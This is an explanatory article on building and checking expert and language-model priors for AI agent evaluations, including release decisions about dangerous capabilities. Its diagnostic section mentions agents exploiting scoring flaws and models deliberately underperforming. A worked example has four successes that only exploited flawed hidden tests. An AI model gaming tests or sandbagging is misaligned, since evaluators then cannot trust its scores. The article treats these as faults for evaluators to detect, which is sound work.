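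A Beta prior with a mean of 30% and a standard deviation of 0.1 is equivalent to 20 observations. A language model that habitually gave a standard deviation of 0.1 would reproduce the expert's Beta(6,14) prior whenever it guessed 30%, whatever the agent and tasks. An analyst can detect this habit by asking the model about a few evaluations that ought to differ greatly in uncertainty, such as a familiar benchmark and one that nobody has attempted.

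Gong and Castro Fernandez got better intervals by asking GPT-4o only for the correlation, not the standard deviation, and looking at the probabilities it assigned to the different numbers it could have written. They spread each number into a small bell curve and chose the width of the curves using 300 correlations with known values. The resulting 95% intervals contained the true correlation 89% of the time. Most of the improvement came from the known values, since a standard rule that set the width without them achieved only 60%.

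Newer and larger models are also overconfident. Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, put 400 questions to eleven models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Many of the answers were percentages, such as the share of Germans who are extremely conscientious, so those questions were similar to asking for a success rate. Each model gave an estimate and a 95% interval. The intervals contained the true value 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and how much reasoning it used.

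Even the best of those figures is much worse than the 65% that O'Hagan reports for the most overconfident people. If errors follow a bell curve, 44% coverage means the real standard deviation is about 3.4 times the stated one. A prior from such a model with a stated worth of 20 observations would then actually be worth less than one.

Larger models gave more accurate estimates. The median error was about 23% of the true value for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 90% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. More reasoning did not consistently help, and in a small trial, web search made the answers worse more often than better. On questions from an American health survey, the models' estimates were systematically low, with a median of 18% when the true median was 40%. An analyst could easily mistake a similar bias in estimates of an agent's performance for informed pessimism.

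Overconfidence varies with the kind of question. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, found that language models' 99% intervals contained the truth 65% of the time on rough-estimation puzzles. They suggest that the models behave as if they sample from their own distribution but ignore its tails.

Both teams corrected the intervals with conformal prediction, which uses questions with known answers to set the width. Hobor and colleagues divided each error on these questions by the width of the model's stated interval, then found the value that about 95% of these ratios did not exceed. For a new question, they multiplied the stated width by this value to get the distance from the estimate to each end of the new interval. Coverage was then close to 95% for most combinations of model and subject.

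Suppose a language model gives 30% for the agent, with a 95% interval from 20% to 40%. Taken at face value, this prior is equivalent to about 80 observations. If the ratio from earlier evaluations is 1.5, the corrected interval widens to 0% to 60%, and the equivalent number of observations drops to about 8.

The correction needs at least 19 seed questions for a 95% interval, and the language model cannot have seen their results in training. A language model can answer questions about a hundred finished evaluations in an afternoon, while a human expert would need months to make the roughly 35 predictions that a fair test requires. But the analyst has to repeat the exercise whenever the language model or the prompt changes.

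### Many answers from one source

Asking a language model the same question many times, or asking several models, may add little information beyond a single answer. In *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, Zou and Liu (2026) asked models from two companies for coefficients in regression problems, such as how strongly floor area affects the price of a house. The errors had correlations between 0.92 and 0.99 across repeated answers, reworded questions and, on most problems, the two companies' models. The average of 20 answers was no more accurate than a single answer.

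If errors about success rates are also correlated at 0.95, the formula for task families makes 20 answers equivalent to 20/(1 + 19 × 0.95), or about 1.05, independent answers. An analyst who added up the counts of 20 Beta(6,14) priors would claim 400 observations when the answers contain only as much information as about 21. Averaging the densities, as Capstick and colleagues did, avoids this false precision but does not correct the shared error.

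Much of the shared error in this study arose because the language models described the effect of each feature on its own, when the regression needed its effect with the other features held constant. When the researchers removed this part of the error, the correlations between models fell, in some cases to 0.09. But on a test with randomly chosen coefficients, the correlations stayed above 0.95, so a better understanding of the question would not have made the answers independent.

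### When such priors help or harm

Capstick and colleagues compared their priors with an uninformative one, which is easy to beat when data are scarce. Zou and Liu used a harder comparison, the best of several ordinary statistical priors. These priors assume that effects are small, and most of them use the data to estimate how small. Zou and Liu chose 18 regression problems by a rule they had written beforehand, and fitted each one to only 20 data points.

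The language model's prior reduced the prediction error by 1.7% to 7.4% on six problems, made little difference on eight, and increased the error by 9% to 57% on the other four. The prior was most useful when the features had meaningful names and the relationships were familiar, as with the strength of concrete. When the researchers replaced the names with labels such as "feature_1", the models returned values at or near zero instead of a guess. The benefit also shrank as data accumulated, and on the housing data it had disappeared by 100 data points.

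Two of the four harmful cases were artificial datasets whose descriptions did not match how the numbers were generated. In another, two features almost completely determined the outcome. The models could use what they knew about a subject without having memorised the particular data. The prior reduced the error by 5.8% on New York house sales from May and June 2026, which took place after the models' training. In three invented physics and economics problems, the language model got the direction of every real effect right and gave zero for the irrelevant features, but it got the sizes of the effects wrong.

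Riegler, Hellton and colleagues (2025), in *Using Large Language Models to Suggest Informative Prior Distributions in Bayesian Statistics*, also found that three language models gave the right direction for every effect in data on heart disease and concrete, but misjudged how wide the priors should be. Each model proposed a confident set of priors and a cautious set. For heart disease, all three rated the confident set higher, although for two of them the cautious set agreed better with the data, so a language model's rating of its own priors doesn't replace checking them.

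Predicting a new AI model's performance also means extrapolating from one population to another, since the past results come from older models. *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction* (Langseth, Hellton and Hammer, 2026) studied this situation with medical, housing and employment data, training on one group and testing on another. Priors from language models improved predictions on four of five datasets, by up to 7.9%. Shuffling the priors between features or flipping their signs at random removed the benefit, so it came from the priors' information about particular features. However, the differences in performance between candidate priors were larger than the average benefit, and cross-validation on the original group could exclude the worst candidates but could not identify the best.

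These results carry over most directly to regression models of evaluation results, which have coefficients for things like task length, difficulty and reasoning effort. A language model can probably predict correctly that longer tasks lower an agent's success rate, but the analyst should take the size of the effect and the width of the prior from earlier models' results. Language models are less reliable for a single success rate, because they estimate levels less well than directions. The best direct evidence on this is GPT-5's average error of 15 points. Descriptions of evaluations that deliberately contain traps may also mislead a language model, as the descriptions of the artificial datasets did.

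For analysts who still want to use such a prior, Zou and Liu recommend mixing it with a weak one and using the data to update the weight on each. On all the external problems, the mixture's error was within 7.5% of the best method's. Suppose an analyst gives equal weight to Beta(6,14) and the flat prior. A score of 13 out of 20 is about five times as probable under the flat prior, so the weight on Beta(6,14) falls from 50% to 17%, and the posterior mean is 61%. If the agent had solved 6 tasks, as expected, the weight on Beta(6,14) would have risen to 74%.

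### What a person may know

Past scores and language models both describe the relationship between models and benchmarks as it was when the data ended. Suppose a developer has started to train its models on thousands of simulated software-repair tasks. Somebody on the staff may know this weeks before the evaluation, while no published score reflects it. BenchPress's predictions would reflect a general improvement through the new model's other scores, but two numbers per model can barely represent a gain in one skill. A language model could account for the change only if somebody put it in the prompt, and its estimate of the effect's size would still be a guess.

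People close to an evaluation also know things that no database contains. The task author may remember that four of the tasks need a software package that the test environment blocks. An engineer may have noticed that the new model often stops early and asks for permission, which the scoring rule counts as a failure. A colleague may suspect that the tasks leaked into the training data.

Such knowledge matters more when the statistical prediction has a high count. Suppose other benchmarks predict 30%, with a count of 40. A staff member who knows about the new training method expects 45%. Using 45% instead raises the posterior mean after 13 successes from 42% to 52%. With a count of 5, as for a prediction from a description, it would rise only from 58% to 61%. A change in training also makes the old pattern less reliable, so the count should fall. With a prior mean of 45% and a count of 20,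 the posterior mean is 55%.

None of these studies tested whether a person's adjustment improves on the statistical prediction. People can overreact to a single piece of news, as forecasters did to OpenAI's o3 result on FrontierMath. A reasonable procedure is to compute the prediction from past scores first, show it to the expert, and ask what they know that the scores could not reflect and how far that knowledge should move the estimate. If the expert has nothing to add, the analyst can use the computed prior.

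## How is an elicited prior checked, before and after the results?

A prior can contain mistakes that nobody notices while producing it, such as a question the expert misread or a fitted curve that implies something the expert doesn't believe. Before the run, the analyst can look for these mistakes by showing the expert what the prior implies. After the run, the analyst can compare the prior with the actual score. A large mismatch means there was something wrong with either the expert's judgement or the evaluation.

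### Reading the prior back to the expert

The expert in the running example gave only a few numbers, but the resulting Beta(6,14) distribution has many other consequences. Some of them concern the success rate, which has only a 3% chance of being above one half. Others concern the score, and these come from the prior predictive distribution, the distribution of test results that the prior implies before anyone runs a test. For 20 tasks, the probability of s successes is

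P(s) = C(20, s) × B(6+s, 34−s)/B(6, 14)

where C(20, s) is the number of ways to choose s tasks out of 20 and B is the beta function. The expected score is 6 out of 20, with a standard deviation of 2.8. The agent has an 89% chance of solving between 2 and 10 tasks, a 7% chance of solving 11 or more, and a 0.8% chance of solving none.

An expert who hears this may object that 11 successes would be very surprising, which means the prior is too wide, or that 11 is quite possible, which means it is too narrow. The analyst then corrects the prior and reads the new numbers back.

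Bockting distinguishes whether a prior faithfully reproduces the expert's answers from whether those answers capture what the expert knows. Reading the numbers back to the expert mainly tests the first. To test the second, analysts can ask the expert whether the questions left out anything important. Bockting adds that the field still lacks a comprehensive framework for evaluating elicited priors, so analysts have to choose their own checks.

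Feedback cannot show that an expert is right. In *Using the Data Agreement Criterion to Rank Experts' Beliefs*, Veen, Stoel and colleagues (2018) asked four directors of a large financial institution to predict the average turnover per professional in the coming quarter. The directors first practised on their own sales teams. Each then gave a central estimate, which they could change after seeing it on a screen, and did the same for the uncertainty around it. All four accepted their final curves, but one curve put most of its probability on values the data did not support.

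### Testing the answers for coherence

The analyst can catch some errors by asking about the same belief in two ways. Suppose the expert is 90% sure that the success rate lies between 15% and 48%, but also gives a 20% chance that it exceeds 50%. These statements contradict each other, because the first leaves only a 10% chance that the rate falls outside the range.

The analyst can also check the prior by splitting up the tasks. If ten of the 20 are easier than the rest, the analyst can ask about each half separately. An expert who says 60% for the easier half and 20% for the harder half implies an overall rate of 40%, or 8 tasks instead of the earlier 6. The analyst should then ask which answer the expert wants to keep, since the detailed one may reflect more thought or may just be two careless guesses.

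Coherence tests reveal slips and misunderstandings, but not a mistaken belief that the expert holds consistently, such as trust in inflated leaderboard scores. An expert who remembers their first answer can also make the second match it without reconsidering the question.

### Simulating results from the prior

With a single success rate, the formula above gives the predicted scores exactly. In a larger model, the analyst simulates them by drawing a value for every parameter from its prior, generating a set of results from those values, and repeating this a few thousand times. In *Applying Bayesian Analysis Guidelines to Empirical Software Engineering Data*, Furia, Torkar and Feldt (2021) make this simulation the first step in judging a statistical model, to check whether the model is plausible given expert knowledge. They then check whether a computer can fit it reliably, and finally whether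 it can capture the real data.

Their introductory example, a model of adult height, uses a prior for the average centred on 170 cm with a standard deviation of 50 cm. About one simulated population in 20 would therefore have an average height below 72 cm or above 268 cm. Nobody believes this, but a few hundred measurements would outweigh the prior. In an evaluation with 20 tasks, an equally careless prior could still affect the result.

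The check is most useful when the analyst repeats it. In *principled bayesian workflow*, the analyst examines the model's consequences in each context that matters, asks for expertise not yet considered, and revises the model until its consequences agree with that expertise well enough for the purpose. For an AI evaluation, separate rounds might cover the total score, the gap between easy and hard tasks, and how often repeated attempts at the same task agree.

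A model can produce realistic simulations and still misdescribe how the data arose. *Against Arianism 3* (2019) discusses an experiment in which people at different levels of drunkenness pumped up a balloon. Tighter priors made the simulated number of pumps more realistic but barely changed the comparison between levels of drunkenness. This odd result prompted a closer look, which showed that the model left out the chance of the balloon popping. A model of agent results could similarly leave out runs that crash or exhaust their token budget. Someone who knows the evaluation has to notice that such runs are missing from the simulations.

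### Asking about imagined results

Imagined results, used earlier to help set the number of equivalent observations, can also test a finished prior. The analyst asks the expert, "If the agent solved 13 of the 20 tasks, would you accept 47.5% as your new estimate?"

Suppose the expert refuses and says 60%. The conversion formula gives a count of only 3.3, which suggests that Beta(6,14) is much too strong. Before weakening it, the analyst should ask about a milder result, such as 8 successes in 20, for which the prior gives a new estimate of 35%. If the expert accepts that, the answer implies a count of 20, so no single Beta distribution can fit both answers. The expert's real view may be "about 30%, but if I'm wrong, I could be completely wrong". An equal mixture of Beta(6,14) and the flat prior can represent this view. It gives 37% after 8 successes and 61% after 13.

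It is much better to discover this before the run, when changing the prior is legitimate. But the expert is only predicting how they would react, and people often revise their estimates too little when they consider data. An expert who accepts 47.5% may be agreeing only because the number is on the screen.

The analyst can also use imagined results, without the expert, to check whether the evaluation could overturn the prior. Evans and colleagues call a prior biased against a hypothesis if the data would probably fail to raise its probability at all, even when the hypothesis is true. If the hypothesis is that the agent solves more than half of such tasks, and its true success rate is 65%, the 20 results would raise the hypothesis's probability above the expert's prior in about 98% of evaluations. The prior therefore has little bias against the hypothesis by this definition.

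A stricter standard is whether the results would make the hypothesis more likely than not. With the expert's prior, the agent would have to solve at least 15 tasks, which an agent with a true rate of 65% would do 25% of the time. With the flat prior, 11 tasks would be enough, and the same agent would solve at least that many 88% of the time. Evaluators who need to detect a rate above one half therefore need more tasks or a weaker prior.

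### Measuring a conflict

Once the results are in, the analyst can test the prior against them. According to *A limit result for the prior predictive*, a prior-data conflict arises where the likelihood is relatively high and the prior is relatively low. In other words, the success rates that best explain the score are ones the expert considered improbable.

The agent in the example solved 13 tasks. Under Beta(6,14), the chance of 13 or more successes is 1.7%, but a very low score would also have been surprising. Evans and Moshonov (2006), in *Checking for Prior-Data Conflict*, therefore add up the probabilities of all scores that are no more likely than the observed one. A score of 13 has a probability of 1.0%. Scores from 14 to 20 are each less likely, and so is a score of zero, at 0.8%. Adding this 0.8% to the 1.7% for 13 or more gives a prior predictive p-value of 2.5%.

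Evans and Moshonov also give a more extreme example, with a Beta(5,20) prior and ten trials. Nine successes give a p-value of about 0.01%, and one success gives 74%. With a flat prior and a fixed number of tasks, the p-value is always 100%, because every score is equally likely. If the testers instead continue until the agent has solved a set number of tasks, the p-value can be lower. For example, it is 2% if they stop at the first success and that comes on the 50th task. The check therefore depends on the stopping rule, although the posterior does not.

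The idea of checking a model against its own predictions goes back to the statistician George Box. In *Sampling and Bayes' Inference in Scientific Modelling and Robustness* (1980), he split a model into a predictive part, used for criticism, and a posterior part, used for estimation. Box (1982) held that Bayes' rule completely solves estimation but cannot supply the most essential part of criticism, which depends on how often data like those observed would occur if the model were right.

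Box's check uses all the data, while Evans and Moshonov use only the part that carries information about the success rate, here the total score. Suppose the agent solves all 20 tasks. Only one sequence of results gives that score, whereas 77,520 sequences give a score of 13, and under Beta(6,14) the perfect sequence is about six times as probable as any one of those. An analyst who compares complete sequences gets an unremarkable p-value of 29% for the perfect score, while one who compares totals gets a p-value below one in a million.

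The analyst can still use the order of successes and failures to test the assumption that tasks are independent and equally hard, because the order doesn't depend on the prior once the total is known. If the agent solved the first 13 tasks and failed the last seven, the analyst should suspect that something broke during the run. Evans and Moshonov recommend checking these assumptions before testing the prior, because a test of the prior makes no sense if the assumptions are wrong. For instance, if the 20 tasks come in four families of five, with a correlation of 0.5 within each family, the standard deviation of the predicted score is 4 tasks instead of 2.8, and a score of 13 is much less surprising.

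A small evaluation can miss a conflict between the prior and the results. With a 5% cut-off, the check detects a conflict only if the agent solves none of the tasks or at least 12. This happens in 76% of evaluations if the agent's true rate is 65%, but in only 25% if it is 50%. Adding tasks helps only up to a point. As *Weak Informativity and the Information in One Prior Relative to Another* (2012) explains, the p-value measures how far the true value lies in the tails of the prior. For a true rate of 50%, the p-value would level off at about 4.7% as the number of tasks grew, because the expert allowed a small chance of such a rate.

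A clear conflict between the prior and the data may also be harmless. If the agent solves 650 of 1,000 tasks, the two conflict, but the prior lowers the estimate only from 65% to 64.3%. The p-value measures how surprising the data are under the prior, so the analyst also has to check how much the prior changes the estimate.

### The data agreement criterion

Another measure compares the expert's prior with what somebody without any prior knowledge would conclude from the data. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures the information lost when one distribution q stands in for another, p:

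KL(p‖q) = ∫ p(θ) log(p(θ)/q(θ)) dθ

Bousquet's data agreement criterion compares the expert's prior with an uninformative benchmark prior. It divides the divergence between the benchmark's posterior and the expert's prior by the divergence between that same posterior and the benchmark prior. A value above 1 means the expert's prior fits the data worse than the benchmark does. With a flat benchmark, the posterior after 13 successes is Beta(14,8). The divergences are 4.90 for the expert's prior and 0.89 for the flat prior, so the criterion is 5.5.

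A simpler comparison is the Bayes factor, the ratio between the probabilities that two priors gave to the actual score. The three measures do not always agree:

| Tasks solved | Prior predictive p-value | Data agreement criterion | Prior that gave the score more probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 86% | 0.02 | Expert's, by a factor of 2.8 |
| 9 | 29% | 1.25 | Expert's, by a factor of 1.5 |
| 11 | 11% | 3.1 | Flat, by a factor of 1.5 |
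| 13 | 2.5% | 5.5 | Flat, by a factor of 4.9 |

The data agreement criterion is much stricter than the others in such a small evaluation. It stays below 1 only for scores from 3 to 8, so a perfectly calibrated expert would fail it 29% of the time. A value slightly above 1 is therefore weak grounds for doubting an expert.

Veen and colleagues used the criterion to rank their four directors against the actual turnover of 104 professionals. Their benchmark gave equal probability to all values between 0 and 5, on a scale they had transformed to protect business data. The Bayes factors below come from Veen, Stoel and colleagues (2019), in *Correction*, which fixed a coding error:

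| Director | KL divergence | Data agreement criterion | Bayes factor in favour of the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.43 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 2.86 | 1.12 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 5.76 | 2.26 | 5.31 |
| 4 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

Both measures rank the fourth director first and the third last, but they order the other two differently. Those two gave almost the same central estimate, which was somewhat wrong, and the second director was more certain of it. The KL divergence penalises that certainty more heavily than the Bayes factor does. An expert who claimed complete certainty in a single value would get the worst possible divergence, but could still get a favourable Bayes factor if the value happened to fit the data.

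Whether an expert counted as being in conflict with the data depended on the benchmark. With some much vaguer benchmarks, even the third director no longer did. The experts' ranking by divergence stayed the same, so Veen and colleagues recommend comparing experts directly with each other unless there is a meaningful benchmark. In AI evaluation, the obvious benchmark is a prediction from past scores, because an expert who can't predict better than that adds nothing.

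Nott, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Checking for prior-data conflict using prior to posterior divergences*, measure how far the data moved the expert from prior to posterior, then calculate the probability, under the prior, of a move at least that large. This check doesn't use the benchmark. In the running example it gives 2.5%, the same as Evans and Moshonov's check.

### Was the expert wrong, or the evaluation?

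The analyst can't tell from a p-value of 2.5% alone what went wrong. The expert may have underestimated the agent, or the evaluation may have overstated its ability. For example, the scoring program could have a bug that accepts broken repairs, or the solutions could have been in the model's training data. A surprisingly low score could also come from a broken test environment, or from a model that did not show its full ability because of poor capability elicitation, frequent refusals or deliberate underperformance. Chance is another possible explanation, since even with a sound prior, a p-value this low occurs about once in 40 evaluations.

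The score alone cannot separate these explanations. Suppose the evaluators initially give a 70% chance that the expert's prior and the evaluation are both sound, 20% that only the expert is wrong, and 10% that the evaluation is faulty. Suppose also that every score is equally likely in each of the last two cases. After 13 successes, the probabilities are 32%, 45% and 23%. An expert's error is still exactly twice as likely as a faulty evaluation because the score was equally likely under both, so only other evidence can change that ratio.

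*Conflict Diagnostics in Directed Acyclic Graphs, with Applications in Bayesian Evidence Synthesis* says that such inconsistencies should lead to a careful re-examination of both the model and the data sources. For an agent evaluation, a sensible order is:

1. Compare the run with the written test definition, including the model version, tools, token budget and number of attempts.
2. Run the scoring program on solutions known to be right and wrong, then grade the agent's 20 attempts by hand.
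3. Read the logs for signs that the agent found the answers or exploited the scorer, and test it on newly written variants of the tasks it solved.
4. If the score was low, look for refusals, crashes and runs that stopped early, and see whether better prompts or tools raise it.
5. Ask the expert which tasks they expected the agent to fail, and why.

The fifth step comes last because an expert who knows the score may start to explain it away. The analyst can reduce this risk by recording the expert's expectations for each task before the run.

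Suppose that grading by hand shows that four of the 13 successful repairs only exploited a flaw in the hidden tests. The corrected score is 9 out of 20, which gives a p-value of 29%, so the score no longer conflicts with the expert's prior. The posterior mean with that prior is 37.5%. In that case the prior was valuable because it led someone to find the flaw.

Checking an agent's successes can only lower its score, so its failures need the same scrutiny. An expert's prior can also bias the evaluation if the team investigates only the results that contradict it. For example, the team would not investigate a scoring bug that raised a bad agent's score to the expected 30%. Every run should therefore get a basic audit, and results that conflict with the prior should get further checks.

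### Letting the data reduce the expert's weight

If the evaluation proves sound, the analyst still needs an estimate. Keeping Beta(6,14) gives 47.5%, but the results have cast doubt on that prior. With a mixture prior, which Zou and Liu recommend for language models' answers, the analyst sets in advance how much such doubt should count. If Beta(6,14) and the flat prior start with equal weights, 13 successes reduce the weight on the expert's prior from 50% to 17%, because that score was 4.9 times as probable under the flat prior. The posterior mean is 0.17 × 47.5% + 0.83 × 63.6%, or 61%.

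Down-weighting, described earlier, instead reduces the prior's count by a fixed fraction whatever the score turns out to be. The posterior means show the difference:

| Tasks solved | Beta(6,14) | Halved prior, Beta(3,7) | Equal mixture | Flat prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 30% | 30% | 30% | 32% |
| 10 | 40% | 43% | 45% | 50% |
| 13 | 47.5% | 53% | 61% | 64% |
| 17 | 57.5% | 67% | 82% | 82% |

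If the agent solves 17 tasks, the mixture puts less than 1% of its weight on the expert's prior, while the halved prior still gives an estimate about 15 points lower than the flat prior does. The mixture therefore suits an expert who is usually right but occasionally far off, while a fixed discount such as halving is better for one who is always somewhat overconfident.

The starting weights matter a great deal. After 13 successes, the posterior mean is 56% if the expert starts with 80% of the weight, and 53% if the expert starts with 90%. Ideally, the weights come from the expert's record. Without a record, the analyst should describe equal weights as a convention.

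Evans and colleagues instead propose replacing the prior with a weaker one that has the same mode. Halving their measure of concentration, a + b − 2, turns Beta(6,14) into Beta(3.5,7.5). The p-value rises to 6%, just above the usual cut-off, and the posterior mean is 53%. *Using prior expansions for prior-data conflict checking* (2019) describes a version where the analyst prepares a series of weaker priors before seeing the data, then moves through them until the conflict disappears. This keeps as much of the expert's view as the check allows, but the estimate jumps at the cut-off. Going from 11 successes to 12 makes the analyst switch from the original prior to the weaker one, which raises the posterior mean from 42.5% to 50%.

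### Reporting more than one answer

All these remedies produce a single number, but readers may disagree with the choice behind it. The analyst can let them compare:

| Prior | Posterior mean | 95% range | Chance that the rate exceeds 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's, Beta(6,14) | 47.5% | 32% to 63% | 37% |
| Halved, Beta(3,7) | 53% | 36% to 71% | 64% |
| Equal mixture | 61% | 38% to 81% | 82% |
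| Flat | 64% | 43% to 82% | 91% |

Here the choice of prior determines whether we conclude that the agent probably solves more than half of such tasks. Readers can ignore the differences between priors unless they change the decision, in which case it is most useful to also report the point at which the answer changes. With a prior mean of 30%, the posterior mean falls below 50% only if the prior is worth more than 15 observations. Readers can then judge whether the expert's knowledge is worth more than 15 observed tasks, which is easier than judging four distributions.

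Such a table shows how much the choice of prior matters, but not which prior is best. It can mislead if the analyst picks the priors after seeing the results, so the list belongs in the time-stamped record with the main prior.

Evans and Moshonov argue that it is informative to know when a prior conflicts with the data, especially if other people will use the results. They are replying to the view that a prior reflecting somebody's honest beliefs needs no check, since a conflict would not necessarily make that person abandon it. Their argument applies to most AI evaluations, whose readers have no reason to share the expert's beliefs.

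### Why the prior has to stay as it was

After seeing 13 successes in 20 results, the expert may say, "I should have said 60%." If the analyst replaces Beta(6,14) with Beta(12,8) and adds the results again, the posterior is Beta(25,15). Its mean is 62.5%, close to the flat prior's answer, but its 95% range is only about 47% to 77%. That range is as narrow as if the team had 40 observations, but it has only 20 results, which contradicted the expert's original view. The new prior adds no independent evidence because the expert based it on those same results.

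Rewriting the prior after the run also makes the conflict check useless, because a prior that anyone can revise to fit the results will never conflict with them. The check can then no longer reveal a scoring bug or a poor forecaster. A mixture or a prepared series of weaker priors avoids this problem because the rule for responding to a surprising result is set before the run.

If the team learns that the expert assumed the wrong set-up, such as a different token budget, it can ask another expert who has not seen the results about the correct one. It can then publish the new analysis beside the original, with the reason for the change, so that readers can judge whether the reason was good.

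### Grading the expert for next time

An unaltered prior can also be scored as a forecast. A scoring rule is proper if experts get their best expected score by stating what they really believe. The logarithmic rule, which takes the natural logarithm of the probability that the expert gave to the actual result, has this property. Scores closer to zero are better:

| Prior stated before the run | Score if the agent solves 6 | Score if it solves 13 |
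|---|---|---|
| Flat | −3.04 | −3.04 |
| Beta(6,14) | −2.01 | −4.64 |
| Beta(24,56), four times as confident | −1.76 | −5.93 |

If the expert claimed four times as much knowledge, they would gain 0.25 points if the agent solved 6 tasks but lose 1.29 if it solved 13. Someone who really believes Beta(6,14) should therefore expect to lose points by exaggerating. After 13 successes, the expert's score and the flat prior's score differ by 1.6 points, which is the logarithm of the Bayes factor of 4.9.

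In small evaluations, experts can improve their expected result on the data agreement criterion by claiming to be less certain than they are, because the criterion compares the prior with a posterior that is itself wide when the data are few. The criterion is still useful for diagnosing conflicts between the prior and the data, but a scheme that rewards experts should use a proper scoring rule.

The ranked probability score is also proper and, unlike the logarithmic rule, gives credit for probability placed close to the actual result. For each possible number of successes, it takes the predicted probability of that number or fewer, subtracts 1 if the result was that number or fewer and 0 otherwise, and squares the difference. The score is the sum of these squares, so lower is better. After 13 successes, the expert's prior scores 5.4 and the flat prior 2.2. If there were 6 successes instead,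 the expert's prior would score 0.7 and the flat prior 2.5.

An expert can't be judged on a single evaluation, because even a good expert will sometimes be surprised. The analyst should average each expert's scores over many evaluations and compare the result with the flat prior and with a prediction from past scores on the same tasks. These evaluations then serve as seed questions for later panels. Grading should wait until the investigation is complete. If the true score was 9, the expert earns −2.62 and beats the flat prior, whereas grading against the faulty score of 13 would have penalised an expert who was roughly right.

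## Should elicited priors count in decisions about dangerous capabilities?

If the 20 tasks test a dangerous skill, such as breaking into computer networks, a prior can affect whether a developer adds safeguards or delays a release. Suppose the developer has promised extra safeguards for any agent that would succeed at more than half of such tasks. After 13 successes, the chance that the agent's true success rate is above half is 37% under the expert's prior and 91% under the flat prior.

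Whether that gap changes the decision depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. If missing a dangerous agent is c times as bad as restricting a harmless one, the developer should restrict the agent when the chance of danger exceeds a cut-off of 1/(1+c). A 37% chance exceeds this cut-off whenever c is above 1.7, so a developer who thinks missing a dangerous agent is at least twice as bad would restrict the agent under either prior. The choice of prior changes the decision only if the cut-off lies between 37% and 91%, for example if the developer restricts an agent only when danger is more likely than not.

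### After a score of zero

Evaluators often run dangerous-capability tests to show that a model can't do something. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) calls the resulting case for release an inability argument. The ideal result is no successes, but zero successes in 20 attempts does not prove that the true success rate is zero.

With a Beta(1,b) prior and no successes in n tasks, the chance that the rate exceeds x is (1−x)^(b+n). Setting this to 5% gives an upper bound that the rate stays below with 95% probability:

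upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/(b+n))

The flat prior has b = 1, so its upper bound after 20 failed tasks is 13.3%. An expert who is confident that the agent is nearly incapable might give Beta(1,19), which has a mean of 5% and counts as 20 observations. The table also includes the running example's expert, who expected 30%:

| Prior | 95% upper bound after 0 of 20 | Chance that the rate exceeds 10% | Tasks without a success needed to be 95% sure it is below 10% |
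|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 13.3% | 10.9% | 28 |
| Beta(1,19) | 7.4% | 1.6% | 10 |
| Beta(6,14) | 25% | 81% | 84 |

Before any test, the Beta(1,19) prior has an upper bound of 14.6%, so the expert's opinion alone provides almost as much reassurance as 20 failed tasks do with a flat prior. But the expert who expected 30% would need three times as many failed tasks to be reassured as someone with a flat prior.

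People who want to misuse an agent can also try more than once. After zero successes in 20 attempts, the chance of at least one success in the next 20 is 49% with the flat prior and 34% with Beta(1,19).

### The case for using expert priors

Tests alone can be too expensive when the acceptable success rate is very low. With a flat prior, an evaluator needs 298 tasks without a success to be 95% sure that the rate is below 1%, which would cost $89,400 at $300 an attempt. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) describes a more extreme case, self-driving cars. Fatal accidents should be so rare that road tests alone might take an infeasible number of miles, so assessors also need evidence from the car's design and verification.

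A flat prior can also give absurd results. Suppose a small chatbot that can barely write working code fails 20 hacking tasks. Under a flat prior, there is still an 11% chance that its success rate on such tasks is above 10%, which nobody who had used the chatbot would believe. Opponents of expert priors can answer that a case this easy hardly needs a formal prior, and that experts are least reliable in the difficult cases.

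Supporters also argue that a written prior exposes judgements that would otherwise stay hidden. People's expectations affect which tasks they choose, how long they spend improving the agent's tools and which odd results they investigate. Once an expert has written down a probability of 5%, others can ask why. But outsiders may be unable to judge the answer, because the developer knows far more about how it trained the model.

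### Incentives, blind spots and sudden jumps

A developer that wants to release a model benefits from a low prior. Suppose its expert estimates a success rate of 5% instead of 30% and still claims knowledge equivalent to 20 observations. If the agent then solves 13 of 20 tasks, the chance that its success rate exceeds one half is 2.7%, compared with 37% under the original prior. The agent would have to solve all 20 tasks to raise that chance above 50%.

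This can happen without dishonesty. Barrett and colleagues warn that people who build a case for their own system may reason towards the conclusion they want. For example, a developer might test hacking ability with tasks that are unlikely to reveal it.

Supporters of expert priors can reply that these incentives affect the whole evaluation and the prior is the easiest part to correct. An outsider can replace Beta(1,19) with another prior and redo the calculation in seconds, but can't easily redo two weeks of half-hearted capability elicitation. This is a good reply as long as the developer publishes the raw scores, because nobody can undo its choice of prior from the posterior alone.

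Independent experts may still err in the same direction. Their recorded errors about AI progress are mostly underestimates, though selective reporting may exaggerate this pattern. In a release decision, underestimating a model's capabilities is usually more dangerous than overestimating them.

A confident prior can also hide a real jump in ability. Suppose a change in training raises the agent's true rate from 5% to 20%, and the agent solves 4 of the 20 tasks. The posterior mean is 12.5% with the confident prior, Beta(1,19), and 22.7% with a flat prior. The check for prior-data conflict gives a p-value of 5.9%, just above the usual cut-off, so it doesn't flag a conflict. A much bigger jump would be obvious, since the probability of a score of 13 or more is about 1 in 100,000 under Beta(1,19). For the smaller jump, an equal mixture of the two priors gives a posterior mean of 19%, which is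 closer to the flat-prior estimate.

These arguments support treating alarming priors differently from reassuring ones. If an expert expects more danger than the results show, the developer may spend time and money on extra tests and safeguards. But if a safety claim depends on a reassuring prior, an expert's mistake could put a dangerous model into use. A developer could therefore use a prior to justify more caution, but claim that a model is safe only if the claim also holds without the reassuring prior. At very low thresholds, this rule might prevent any release, because nobody could afford enough tests. Evaluators who must rely on expert knowledge at those thresholds can still limit how much they trust it.

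### Sceptical and concerned priors

Statisticians who monitor clinical trials sometimes analyse the same results with two priors, one representing a sceptic who doubts that the treatment works and the other an enthusiast who expects it to work. The trial can stop early for success if the results would convince the sceptic that the treatment works, and for failure if they would convince the enthusiast that it doesn't.

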